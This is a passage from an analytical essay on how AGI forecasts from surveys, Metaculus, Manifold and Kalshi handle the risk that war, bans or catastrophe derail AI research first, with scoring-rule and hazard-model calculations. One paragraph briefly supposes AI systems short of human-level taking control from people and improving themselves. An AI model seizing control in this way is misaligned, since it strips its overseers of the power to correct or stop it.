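Statisticians can narrow such ranges by adding assumptions. Heckman and Honoré's *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which extra information about each case reveals how the risks are linked. For example, a factor that changes one risk but not the other might help. According to *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026), data can't test any assumption that narrows the range. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026), however, derives a test for one set of such assumptions. But all these methods need many comparable cases, and there is only one history of AI, which so far contains neither AGI nor a derailment.

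Anyone correcting a published date therefore has to judge how the two risks are linked. Suppose the published figure is a disruption-removed 50% by 2035 and the analyst puts the risk of disruption at 25%. The unconditional forecast is 37.5% if the two are independent and 33% if disruption is more likely in fast worlds, as in the example. It could be anything from 25% to 50%. If the analyst knew that the published figure was a true conditional forecast, 44% in this example, they could multiply it by the 75% chance of no disruption to get 33%, whatever the link. The survey answers are probably closer to the disruption-removed kind, so a correction that gives a single date is more precise than the evidence allows.

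### When the catastrophe comes before anyone calls it AGI

AI might also cause a catastrophe before anyone has announced or measured human-level AI. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey results objected that AI could kill everyone without people ever observing HLMI or full automation of labor, so forecasts of those milestones are little help in predicting when AI will become that dangerous.

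Whether such an event counts as the arrival of AGI depends on the definition. The AI Impacts definition of HLMI requires only that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people be feasible, so HLMI would have arrived if the AI responsible could already do this. The same AI would never count under a definition that requires a company to announce AGI or a panel of experts to agree that it exists.

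A less capable AI could be just as destructive. A system that was very good at hacking or designing viruses but useless at most jobs might bring down industrial civilisation, with or without a human attacker directing it. That would be a derailment under any of these definitions, and AI progress would have caused it.

In a third case, AI causes a catastrophe before HLMI arrives but does not delay it. Suppose AI systems that still fall short of HLMI take control from people, keep the data centres running and improve themselves until they reach HLMI a year later. Human scientific activity has ended, so a respondent following the AI Impacts instruction should leave this future out, even though HLMI still arrives, perhaps early. The instruction does not address this case, although between a third and a half of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced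 AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad.

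## What happens to a forecasting question if catastrophe comes before AGI?

Suppose a nuclear war ends AI research in 2035 but a forecasting platform survives. Its staff could treat an open question about AGI in several ways:

- They could cancel it, so that nobody gains or loses anything.
- They could count the war as a failure of AGI to arrive. "Will AGI arrive by 2040?" would resolve No, and "When will AGI arrive?" would resolve as later than the upper bound.
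- They could wait. If research recovered and produced AGI in 2070, the answer to the date question would be 2070. If it never recovered, the question would run until it reached the upper bound.
- If the rules said nothing about catastrophe, they would have to choose one of these after the event.

If a catastrophe before AGI cancels the question, the published forecast is conditional on no catastrophe coming first. The forecast is unconditional if the question instead resolves No or stays open. Neither of the two main Metaculus questions on AGI has a rule for catastrophe, so readers have to infer the kind of forecast from the rest of the wording.

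### The wording of the two Metaculus questions

Metaculus opened a question about "weakly general" AI in January 2020 and a harder one about "general" AI that August. The April 2030 estimate comes from the harder question.

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the easier question in full. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
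- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which test common sense with ambiguous sentences
- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

The play-money prediction market Manifold has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which gives the criteria in a slightly older wording. The system must assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, score highly across a broad set of exam subjects, solve 90% of interview-level programming problems, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine.

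Neither text mentions war, bans, extinction or any other catastrophe, or tells forecasters to assume research continues. On a plain reading, both questions therefore ask for an unconditional forecast, so someone who expects a war to stop AI research should put some probability on "later or never".

Both questions do contain another condition, that the system must have been "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The answer is the first date on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report describes the system, even if people agree only later that it met the criteria. A credible statement by its developers is enough, without a demonstration.

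Because the question requires a public report, some events can delay its resolution without delaying AGI. If a company finished a qualifying system in June 2031 and a war broke out before anybody described it publicly, the question would stay open. A secret state programme could have a similar effect in peacetime. It might bring AGI forward by two years but keep it classified for five, so the question would resolve later even though AGI arrived sooner. In mid-2026 Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that a group within a government project will develop the first AGI, so most of them probably don't expect secrecy to change the resolution date much.

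The testing requirement may matter more. In mid-2026 the easier question was still open, with a median forecast of September 2027. School mathematics is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. One trader on a related Manifold market bet against weak AGI because of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that a single unified system must pass every test. Someone also has to choose to run these tests, and few companies would make money by testing their best model on an old video game.

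### Would Metaculus cancel them?

In its FAQ, Metaculus describes two outcomes for questions that it can't resolve normally. A question resolves as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for example because news reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but one of the question's key assumptions has failed, or when the criteria don't cover what happened. In both cases it scores nobody, so forecasters get no credit for foreseeing the problem. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023, after it had opened the two AGI questions, so Ambiguous was the only outcome of this kind when they opened.

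The FAQ says that questions often contain assumptions, "many of which are unstated". Its examples are fairly mundane, such as a data source keeping the same methodology or an organisation providing information about an event. It advises question writers to specify what happens if an assumption fails, but says they don't always do so because these failures are hard to anticipate.

The survival of industrial civilisation could be one of these unstated assumptions. The AGI question writers were interested in how fast AI would improve, and there is no sign that they had nuclear war in mind. Metaculus also tries to be fair to forecasters who read a question carefully but understand it differently. If half of them assumed that a war would cancel the question and half did not, annulling it might seem fairest.

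The case for leaving the questions open is stronger, though. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text whenever it can. Under that text, the answer is the date when a qualifying system is first publicly described, and after a war it would be clear that nobody had published such a description. Metaculus has treated ordinary delays this way. It asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, on a scale that ended on 29 March 2022. When that date passed without a launch, it resolved the question as later than the upper bound, regardless of the reason for the delay.

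A ban on advanced AI or a war over Taiwan would almost certainly leave both Metaculus AGI questions open. Metaculus would have a good reason to annul them only after something close to a general collapse, when it might not have the staff to do so.

### What forecasters put beyond the upper bound

If the questions are unconditional, the probability beyond the upper bound should include every future in which a catastrophe permanently ends AI research. Both questions have an open upper bound, so forecasters can put probability past it. A closed bound would make every forecast conditional on AGI arriving within the range, regardless of the rules about catastrophe.

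The table shows how much probability forecasters put there on three occasions.

| Question | Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the distribution | Beyond the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 2.7% (after 2199) |
| General AI | February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1.7% (after 2199) |
| Weakly general AI | July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1.5% (after 2200) |

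The December 2024 figures come from Metaculus' page for the general question, the February figures from a later copy of that page, and the last row from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

These figures allow for only a very small risk of derailment. If AGI and derailment each have a constant hazard, derailment's share of the combined hazard equals the chance that AGI never arrives. In February 2025 the median was about 5.1 years away, which implies a combined hazard of about 14% a year. If all of the 1.7% represented permanent derailment, its hazard would be 1.7% of that, or 0.24% a year. The same calculation for December 2024 gives 0.28%. The probability beyond the bound fell by more than a third in two months, but the implied yearly risk barely changed, because a shorter wait for AGI leaves less time for derailment.

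Even 0.24% is a high estimate, because the 1.7% also has to cover outcomes other than derailment. A forecaster with a five-year median who thought the annual risk of permanent derailment was 2% should put about 13% of their probability beyond the bound.

Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, gave an 80–90% chance that AGI would ever arrive, and attributed the other 10–20% to catastrophes from which humanity can't recover. The group called the figure very uncertain. Part of the difference from Metaculus is that AGI looked further away in early 2023, which left more time for a catastrophe to come first. But even with a median 15 to 20 years away, a 0.24% annual risk of catastrophe would give only about a 5% or 6% chance that AGI never arrives, well below Samotsvety's range.

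Forecasters on Metaculus may think that catastrophe is less likely, but the site's methods could also make the figure too small. A bell curve centred on 2030 puts almost no probability after 2199 unless the forecaster deliberately shifts some there. Metaculus also designed its combined forecast to be fairly insensitive to outliers, so a minority who put 20% after 2199 may hardly affect it. Other forecasters may expect Metaculus to annul the question after a catastrophe, and would then have no reason to put any probability after 2199.

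Metaculus appears to have since moved the end of the general question's scale from 2199 to 2080. If so, the probability beyond the end of the scale now includes AGI that arrives between those years, so a new figure isn't comparable with the old 1.7%.

The "key factors" that users list beside the questions are better evidence that some forecasters think about derailments. In December 2026, the factors listed for the general question on Metaculus included a Chinese war with Taiwan, a burst funding bubble, strong US regulation and export controls. Most of the labels showing whether a factor hastens or delays AGI seem to be reversed. For example, the page marked a loss of funding as hastening AGI and more reliable AI agents as delaying it.

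The votes on these factors don't measure anything precisely. In October 2025, the top factor on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was the Taiwan war, with 27 votes. An AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, presumably a joke about Hitler, had 22. The list shows that forecasters think about derailments, but it can't show that anybody moved probability to "later or never" because of them.

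### Manifold and Kalshi

Manifold's copy of the general question uses the original's resolution criteria, so it also has no rule for catastrophe. But its scale ends in 2100, and the criteria don't cover what happens if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

This matters more on Manifold than on Metaculus because Manifold displays an average date, which was about 2036. Suppose traders thought there was a 5% chance that AGI would never arrive, and expected the market to settle at 2100 in that case. The other 95% would have to average about 2033, so the small chance of "never" would add more than three years. A median would move by a few months at most, since it doesn't depend on how far away the late dates are.

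Questions with a deadline usually avoid the problem, because they have a default answer. Another Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, was to resolve Yes if industry experts agreed that AI had met the criteria of the easier Metaculus question by then, and No otherwise. A No could therefore result from a war, a ban, or ordinary slow progress. The market's weakness was its reliance on experts, and one user declined to bet because the experts might be biased.

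Kalshi's contracts work the same way, but with real money. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows the rule for one contract, which pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has achieved AGI. OpenAI is the only source listed for checking the outcome. In April 2026 the contracts implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

Like the rule for Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI, the displayed rule for the OpenAI contract makes no exception for catastrophe. The No side would also win if OpenAI went bankrupt, lost its name in a merger, or followed legal advice never to use the word "AGI". These risks to OpenAI, on top of the risks to AI as a whole, are one reason to expect a lower price than for the broader contract, which stood at 71% two months later for an announcement before 2030. The most obvious reason is that a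 competitor could reach AGI first.

### A question that counts only if there is a catastrophe

Some Metaculus questions do the opposite and score forecasters only if a catastrophe happens. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The 384 forecasters gave this a 30% chance, with a spread from 10% to about 67%.

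A related Metaculus question asks when an AI catastrophe will happen. It counts only catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the human population within five years. If none happens before 2100, the question resolves as ambiguous, so every forecast is conditional on a catastrophe before then.

Most readers would notice the condition there because the question's title begins with "If". An AGI question that resolved as ambiguous after a catastrophe would be just as conditional, but its title could still be "When will AGI arrive?".

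Conditional questions also discourage careful forecasting when the condition is unlikely. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century has little reason to spend an afternoon on the date question, because they think it has a 95% chance of going unscored.

### What each rule rewards

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, a 10% chance that a catastrophe comes first and prevents it, and a 30% chance that neither happens. The forecaster wants the best possible score on the question "Will AGI arrive by 2040?"

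Platforms try to use proper scoring rules, under which honest probabilities score best on average. A common one is the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who reports a probability *p* gets ln *p* if the answer is Yes and ln(1 − *p*) if it is No, where ln is the natural logarithm. (These scores are negative, and zero would be perfect.)

If a catastrophe resolves the question No, the forecaster expects a Yes 60% of the time and a No 40% of the time. The average score is

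0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

It is highest where a small change in *p* makes no difference, which is where 0.6/*p* = 0.4/(1 − *p*). That gives *p* = 60%, the forecaster's actual probability.

If a catastrophe cancels the question, the 10% contributes nothing whatever the forecaster reports. The average score is now

0.6 ln *p* + 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The expected score is highest when 0.6/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6/0.9, or 67%. Any proper scoring rule, not just the logarithmic one, leads to the same answer, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probability among the futures that count, and AGI arrives in 60 of those 90.

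The rules change the question to "Will AGI arrive by 2040, given that no catastrophe prevents it?", so the forecaster who reports 67% is answering it honestly.

If a Metaculus question's rules don't mention catastrophe, the best forecast depends on whether the forecaster expects administrators to resolve the question as No or cancel it after one. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of AGI by the deadline and a 10% chance that nuclear war comes first. The best forecast is 60% if war would resolve the question as No, 67% (0.6/0.9) if it would cancel the question, and 63% (0.6/0.95) if the two are equally likely. Two people who agree completely about AI and war could therefore report anything from 60% to 67% because they disagree about what the administrators would do.

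The incentive to adjust a forecast to the resolution rules is weak. Metaculus' Baseline score gives 100 points for a correct forecast made with certainty and none for a forecast of 50%. If a catastrophe would cancel the question, the forecaster expects about 7.4 points from reporting 67% and 6.1 from reporting 60%. If a catastrophe would resolve it No, the expected scores are about 1.5 and 2.9 points. The better forecast gains only a little over one point in either case, so most people probably don't read the rules closely enough to make the adjustment.

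Cancellation can have a much larger effect on questions about a date. In the earlier example, the median wait for AGI was 24 years if nothing could stop research, and a 2% annual risk of permanent derailment raised the unconditional median to 38 years. Suppose Metaculus promised to annul a question if a derailment came first, and set the upper bound almost two centuries away. By then either AGI or a derailment would almost certainly have happened, so forecasts would be scored almost only in futures where AGI came first. The median wait in those futures is 14 years, so the scoring would reward a forecaster for answering 14 years instead of the unconditional 38.

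Metaculus warns in its FAQ that a yes-or-no question is biased if it has no clear way to resolve No, because its only realistic outcomes are then Yes and Annulled. A date question with a distant upper bound and a promise to annul after a catastrophe would have the same problem. The two AGI questions avoid it, probably by accident, because they have no catastrophe clause.

### When nobody can collect

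The calculation for a question that resolves No assumes that the forecaster values a win after a catastrophe as much as any other win. This isn't true if the catastrophe kills the forecaster or destroys the exchange.

Suppose one contract pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2040, and another pays a dollar if it doesn't. Under the rules, a catastrophe resolves the question as No. A trader has the same beliefs as before (60% for AGI, 10% for catastrophe and 30% for neither) and doesn't expect to survive the catastrophe. Any money the trader doesn't bet will stay in a savings account until 2040.

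Let the price of the Yes contract be *x* dollars. A trader who buys it gains 1 − *x* in the 60 futures with AGI and loses *x* in the 30 with neither AGI nor catastrophe. In the ten catastrophe futures the trader loses the stake, but the savings account would have been worthless too, so this loss doesn't matter. The trader breaks even when 0.6(1 − *x*) = 0.3*x*, at a price of 67 cents.

Under the rules, the ten futures that end in extinction resolve No, but no trader can profit from them. Even someone who is sure that the market underestimates the risk of extinction can't make money by betting on it, so nobody pushes the price down to 60 cents. The price stays where traders would set it if extinction cancelled the question.

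The result changes if the trader would otherwise spend the money and enjoy it before the catastrophe. Leaving interest aside, a Yes contract is then worth 60 cents, because it pays a usable dollar in 60 futures out of 100. A No contract is worth only 30 cents, because ten of its 40 payouts come too late to use. If Yes costs 65 cents and No costs 35, neither is worth buying. The same is true whenever Yes costs between 60 and 70 cents, so this trader has no reason to correct a market price in that range.

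Most of the derailments people discuss wouldn't kill the traders, though. An exchange could still pay the No side after a ban on advanced AI or a crash in AI investment, and probably after a war over Taiwan. Traders therefore have a good reason to include these risks, and the problem is limited to the most extreme catastrophes. If the trader expected to survive half of the ten catastrophe futures, with savings and winnings intact, the break-even price would fall from 67 to 63 cents.

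A disaster that traders survive can even push the price too low. If a dollar is worth 50% more to someone living through an economic collapse, people will pay extra for the No contract as insurance. In the example, if all ten catastrophes were of this kind, the break-even price for Yes would be 57 cents, below the true probability of 60%.

AGI could also change what money is worth. If it made everyone so rich that an extra dollar mattered half as much, a Yes contract would pay out when money mattered less to the winner, and its break-even price would drop to 43 cents even if the dollar kept its normal value after a catastrophe. This error is larger than any the catastrophe rule produces, and it goes in the opposite direction. It is hard to tell whether traders consider it. Most of Kalshi's AGI contracts pay out if AGI is announced within a few years, and a company can announce AGI long before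 anybody becomes rich from it.

Metaculus forecasters play for points and reputation, so the value of a dollar doesn't affect them, but they also can't benefit from a good score after they die. With an upper bound of 2199, this matters even without a catastrophe, because almost nobody who forecasts today will be alive to receive credit for the probability they put beyond the bound. Putting 10% there lowers the rest of the forecast by a tenth, so the forecaster scores slightly worse in every future in which AGI arrives during their lifetime. An upper bound of 2080 reduces this problem, since many younger forecasters can expect to live that long.

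A Metaculus question about human extinction is an extreme case of the same problem. In mid-2026, 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The site's separate question about existential risk had shown a 28% risk if AGI arrived in the 2030s. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because an existential catastrophe could take longer than five years or leave people alive but permanently powerless. Some of the 168 forecasters surely meant what they reported. But a forecaster who wanted only points would answer as close to zero as the site allows, whatever the real risk, because nobody would be left to resolve the question as Yes.

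## How much of the reported dates can the assumption explain?

The closest thing to a test of the no-disruption clause is the gap in the AI Impacts surveys between the forecast dates for HLMI, where the question included the clause, and those for full automation of labor (FAOL), where it didn't. In 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI, from 1,714 people, gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The combined forecast for FAOL, from 774 people, gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

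Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so the two sets of dates should be close. If the clause were the only difference between the questions, the risk of disruption would have to explain all 69 years between the medians.

The assumption isn't the only difference between the two questions. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know its cause. They think respondents' expectations of disruption could "conceivably" explain it, but they also offer other explanations. Respondents may have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as involving physical work. They may have estimated when workplaces would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Or the questions about particular occupations that came just before FAOL may have changed how respondents thought about it.

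The physical-work explanation looks weak. Respondents expected that in 17 years AI would be able to wire a new house, and they expected AI researchers, who work mostly at computers, to be automated later than surgeons.

The effect of the earlier questions is more plausible. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, a step that did not precede the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers and found 91 in computing and mathematics, 77 in the sciences and 56 in healthcare. Someone who has just named mathematicians is probably still thinking about the hardest job to automate when they answer the FAOL question.

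### One yearly risk can't close both gaps

The constant-hazard model can be used to check whether disruption could be the main cause. Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and FAOL respondents allowed for permanent derailments while HLMI respondents ignored them. The table shows the annual risk of derailment that would turn each HLMI date into the matching FAOL date. The dates and the numbers of answers (in brackets) come from Grace and colleagues.

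| Survey | HLMI, 10% and 50% dates | FAOL, 10% and 50% dates | Annual risk needed to match the 10% dates | Annual risk needed to match the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 and 2061 (259) | 2036 and 2138 (97) | 9% | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 2029 and 2060 (461) | 2050 and 2164 (202) | 13% | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 2027 and 2047 (1,714) | 2037 and 2116 (774) | 23% | 2.9% |

In every survey, the risk needed to explain the 10% dates is at least six times the risk needed to explain the 50% dates. A 2.9% risk would move the 2023 survey's 10% date by about three months, but the actual gap is ten years. A 23% risk would leave only about a 10% chance that full automation ever happened, so there would be no 50% date.

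Even 2.9% is high, because a respondent who believed it would think there is a roughly even chance that something permanently stops AI research before it succeeds.

A derailment risk that varies over time doesn't explain the reported dates either. By 2037 the HLMI curve has reached about 33%. For FAOL to be at only 10%, derailments must have prevented it in 70% of the futures in which it would otherwise have arrived by then. So at most 30% of all futures can still be free of derailment in 2037. The HLMI curve rises by about another 48 percentage points by 2116, but at most 30% of that rise, or about 14 points, can count toward FAOL. FAOL would then reach at most 24% by 2116, less than half the probability respondents gave it.

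This argument assumes that derailments are equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow. If rapid progress provokes bans and wars, the assumption can explain the reported dates, but only if derailments stop 70% of the arrivals due before 2037 and about one in six of those due later. It is hard to believe that AI researchers in 2023 had anything like those rates in mind when they answered a question about jobs.

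The clause could more plausibly explain another gap in the same survey. Respondents put the solution of a famous open mathematics problem 27 years away, three years later than HLMI, although HLMI means that machines can do every task, including that one. The mathematics question didn't have the clause, and a believable derailment risk of about 0.7% a year would account for the three years. But only around 250 people answered each task question, and the example of a Millennium Prize problem may have daunted them into giving later dates.

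### Changes in format and definition do as much

The two formats of the HLMI question produced very different dates, even though both included the clause. The 875 people who saw fixed probabilities and filled in years gave a combined median of 17 years, while the 837 who saw fixed years and filled in probabilities gave a combined median of 34 years.

In the constant-hazard model, adding a 3.4% annual risk of permanent derailment would have the same effect on a 17-year median. So a change unrelated to wars or bans moved the date as much as that alarming level of risk would have. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post about estimates of existential risk, interprets the HLMI–FAOL gap as a sign that the experts weren't thinking carefully. That may be harsh on people answering a 16-minute survey, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that half of them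 were factoring in a catastrophe without saying so.

Some evidence also suggests that asking about labor makes forecasts later even without the clause. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months forecasting and debating threats to humanity. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the institute, superforecasters gave this a 21% chance by 2050. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation, and superforecasters gave that only a 13% chance by 2070. The experts gave about 46% by 2050 on the first question and 25% by 2070 on the second.

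Neither question seems to have told forecasters to ignore disruption. The later question had more respondents and no reward for accuracy, so the two differ in more than their definitions. Still, the forecast fell even though the deadline was 20 years later, which suggests that the definition has a large effect, and the FAOL question also asks about replacing workers.

### What forecasters expect from catastrophes

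A more direct way to judge the size of the correction is to use forecasts of disruption itself. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 20%, where a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

The superforecasters' 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is a risk of 0.12% a year when spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022. If every such catastrophe ended AI research for good, this risk would delay a 24-year median by about half a year. The experts' 20% is a risk of 0.29% a year, which would delay it by a little over one year.

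The same superforecasters gave 2060 as the date for a system much like the one in the Metaculus question on general AI. Removing their risk of catastrophe would bring that date forward by only about a year. They did consider catastrophe, though. Hadshar quotes one team whose latest forecasts were "never" because it put the chance of human extinction over such long periods above 5%. Other teams mentioned legislation and deliberate slowing. One thought a war might halt progress, but that an arms race could speed it up.

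The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a later survey of a different panel, conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030. That is about 0.22% a year, which would add ten months to a 24-year median.

Much of that 15%, however, is risk that couldn't delay AGI. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so most of the catastrophes would come after AGI. Experts gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in this scenario, but only 1% by 2030. A disruption has time to delay AGI if progress is slow, but in that case they put the AI-related risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.

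### The risks that fall below the threshold

A threshold of 800 million deaths is a very strict test of disruption. A blockade of Taiwan, a worldwide ban on large training runs or a collapse of AI investment could each stop research for years without killing nearly that many people. The half-year figure therefore reflects only the effect of the most extreme derailments.

Estimates for the rest are harder to find and don't measure quite the right thing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Counting each restriction as a permanent derailment would imply a risk of more than 10% a year.

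That would be a mistake, because a company can keep doing research with a model it isn't allowed to release. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count for the question because both models had already been released. METR's later estimate of the pace at Anthropic suggests that it didn't stop the research either.

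A serious accident might lead to a halt in AI development. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some panelists expected such an event to lead to protective laws before anything worse happened. To adjust the reported dates for this risk, an analyst would also need to know how likely an accident is to cause a halt and how long the halt would last. The survey's published highlights include neither estimate.

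Samotsvety's 10–20% chance that an unrecoverable catastrophe prevents AGI falls between the tournament's figures and the higher ones. If hazards are constant and the median AGI date is the group's 2043, that chance is equivalent to roughly 0.4–1% a year. This would add two to five years to a 24-year median, although it excludes bans and crashes from which research recovers.

### A forecast with a 62% chance of derailment

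Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders give the highest explicit estimate. Their *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, which defined transformative AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They multiply the chances of clearing ten obstacles. Five are technical or industrial, and the other five are derailments that the world has to avoid:

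| Possible derailment by 2043 | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |

The product is about 38%, which implies a 62% chance that something derails AGI before 2043. Over 20 years, that is a risk of 4.9% a year, about 40 times the superforecasters' figure. Most of the difference comes from which events each estimate counts. Regulation and war make up most of the 62% risk, and either can delay AGI past 2043 without killing a tenth of humanity.

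*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* puts the overall chance at 0.4%, and removing the five derailments would raise it only to about 1.1%. The low estimate comes mostly from the technical obstacles, and critics concentrated on those. A long comment in the paper's forum discussion calls the argument "unreasonably conjunctive", meaning that it requires success at every step when a big success at one could make up for failure at another. The commenter compares this to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above its average by calculating the chance that each of the five is above its own.

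One of the pair replied that each probability they multiply assumes success at the earlier steps, and that some would be far lower otherwise. The commenter had stopped after three technical steps, so the exchange didn't cover war or regulation.

The same issue matters for the derailments, because they overlap. A war over Taiwan, for example, could easily cause a depression. If each figure is conditional on the world having avoided the derailments listed above it, the chance of avoiding all five is 38%. If a reader takes the figures as five separate estimates, that chance could be anywhere from 15%, if no two derailments happen together, to 70%, if they overlap as much as possible.

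Multiplying by 38% makes sense if AGI could arrive only near the end of the period, after nearly all the risk of derailment has passed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves advise anyone who thinks AGI is five to ten years away to lower the odds of derailment. The HLMI curve gives a 44% chance by 2043. Multiplying that by 38% gives 17%, but spreading the same risk evenly over the 20 years gives 29%.

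Nothing on their list has stopped AI research in the three and a half years since they wrote. This is weak evidence that the risk of derailment is below 4.9% a year, because even at that rate there was about an 84% chance of no derailment in that time.

The next table compares the estimates, treating every derailment as permanent. This overstates the effect of derailment in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, which also counts delays that end after 2043.

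| Estimate | Annual risk | A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 becomes | A 24-year median becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.12% | 49% | 24.5 years |
| Tournament domain experts | 0.29% | 49% | 25 years |
| Samotsvety | 0.4–1% | 45–48% | 26–29 years |
| Risk needed to explain the FAOL median | 2.9% | 38% | 93 years |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 4.9% | 31% | never |

On the first three estimates, disruption explains at most five of the 69 years between the HLMI and FAOL medians. The last estimate is more than enough to explain the gap between the medians, but it would move the 10% date by less than six months, leaving over nine of the ten years between the 10% dates unexplained. All of these estimates assume that FAOL respondents were thinking about disruption. Nobody had asked them to, so the clause probably contributes even less to the gap.

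### The experiment nobody has run

No published survey appears to have randomly shown the clause to some respondents and not others. Grace and colleagues could easily have done so in 2023, when they randomly assigned the two answer formats and tried new wordings of two other questions, each on a random half of the people who got that question. In one of those tests, they added an example about biased AI to a question on safety research and detected no effect.

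The simplest experiment would split the HLMI respondents in two and remove the "no major disruption" assumption from the question for one half. A better one would also split the FAOL respondents and include the assumption for only one half. If the FAOL median stayed near 2116 with the assumption included, the assumption could not explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates.

A third group should be told to account for wars, bans and other disruptions. Removing the clause doesn't prompt respondents to think about disruption, so the first two groups might give the same dates even if everyone expected it. Comparing those two groups would measure how the clause affects ordinary answers, while comparing the clause group with the third would measure how much disruption researchers expect when prompted to consider it.

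The results should cover the 10% and 90% dates as well as the median. If respondents allow for a steady risk of permanent derailment, the 10% date should hardly move, the median should move more, and some respondents should stop giving a 90% date. If the clause only puts people in an optimistic mood, all three dates might shift together.

Researchers' answers vary so widely that such an experiment could detect only a large shift in the dates. Grace and colleagues compared answers in the fixed-probabilities format and found that the 50% date had moved about 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023, with a margin of error of roughly five years either way. Based on that margin, splitting the 875 people who used this format in 2023 into two equal groups would reliably detect a shift of about six years. That is enough to detect the 14 years that a 2% annual risk would add, but not the half-year implied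 by the superforecasters' estimate. Detecting a half-year shift would take some 70,000 people in each group, and AI Impacts found addresses for only 20,066 people in total.

Asking each person for both dates, one with the clause and one without, would require far fewer people, since differences between optimists and pessimists would cancel out. But respondents would see what the researchers were testing, and some would change their second answer because they thought they were supposed to.

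## How can a question show disruption risk instead of hiding it?

One way is to ask separately whether AGI will arrive and, if it does, when. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its 2026 panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a date of 2050 if they do. Readers can combine the two answers into a rough unconditional forecast.

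### From 80% and 2050 to a plain forecast

The panel estimates that 80 out of 100 futures have AGI before 2100. The unconditional median is the year by which 50 of the 100 have it. Those 50 are 62.5% of the 80, so the median is the year in which the experts' conditional curve reaches 62.5%. That curve reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and linear interpolation puts 62.5% at roughly 2057.

| Chance of AGI | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Counting every future |
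|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | about 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | about 2057 |
| 75% | 2065 | some time between 2065 and 2100 |

The early date moves by three years and the median by seven. The superforecasters also gave 80%, so their slightly earlier date of 2047 needs the same kind of correction.

This calculation wrongly treats the group's medians as one person's forecast. Suppose one expert gives a 40% chance that AGI ever arrives and a date of 2035 if it does, another gives 80% and 2050, and a third gives 95% and 2070. The medians are 80% and 2050, as in the survey. But once futures without AGI are included, the first expert's probability never reaches 50%, the second's reaches it around 2057, and the third's soon after 2070. The median date is then in the early 2070s. The institute has everyone's answers, so it could avoid the problem by converting each person's forecast before taking the median.

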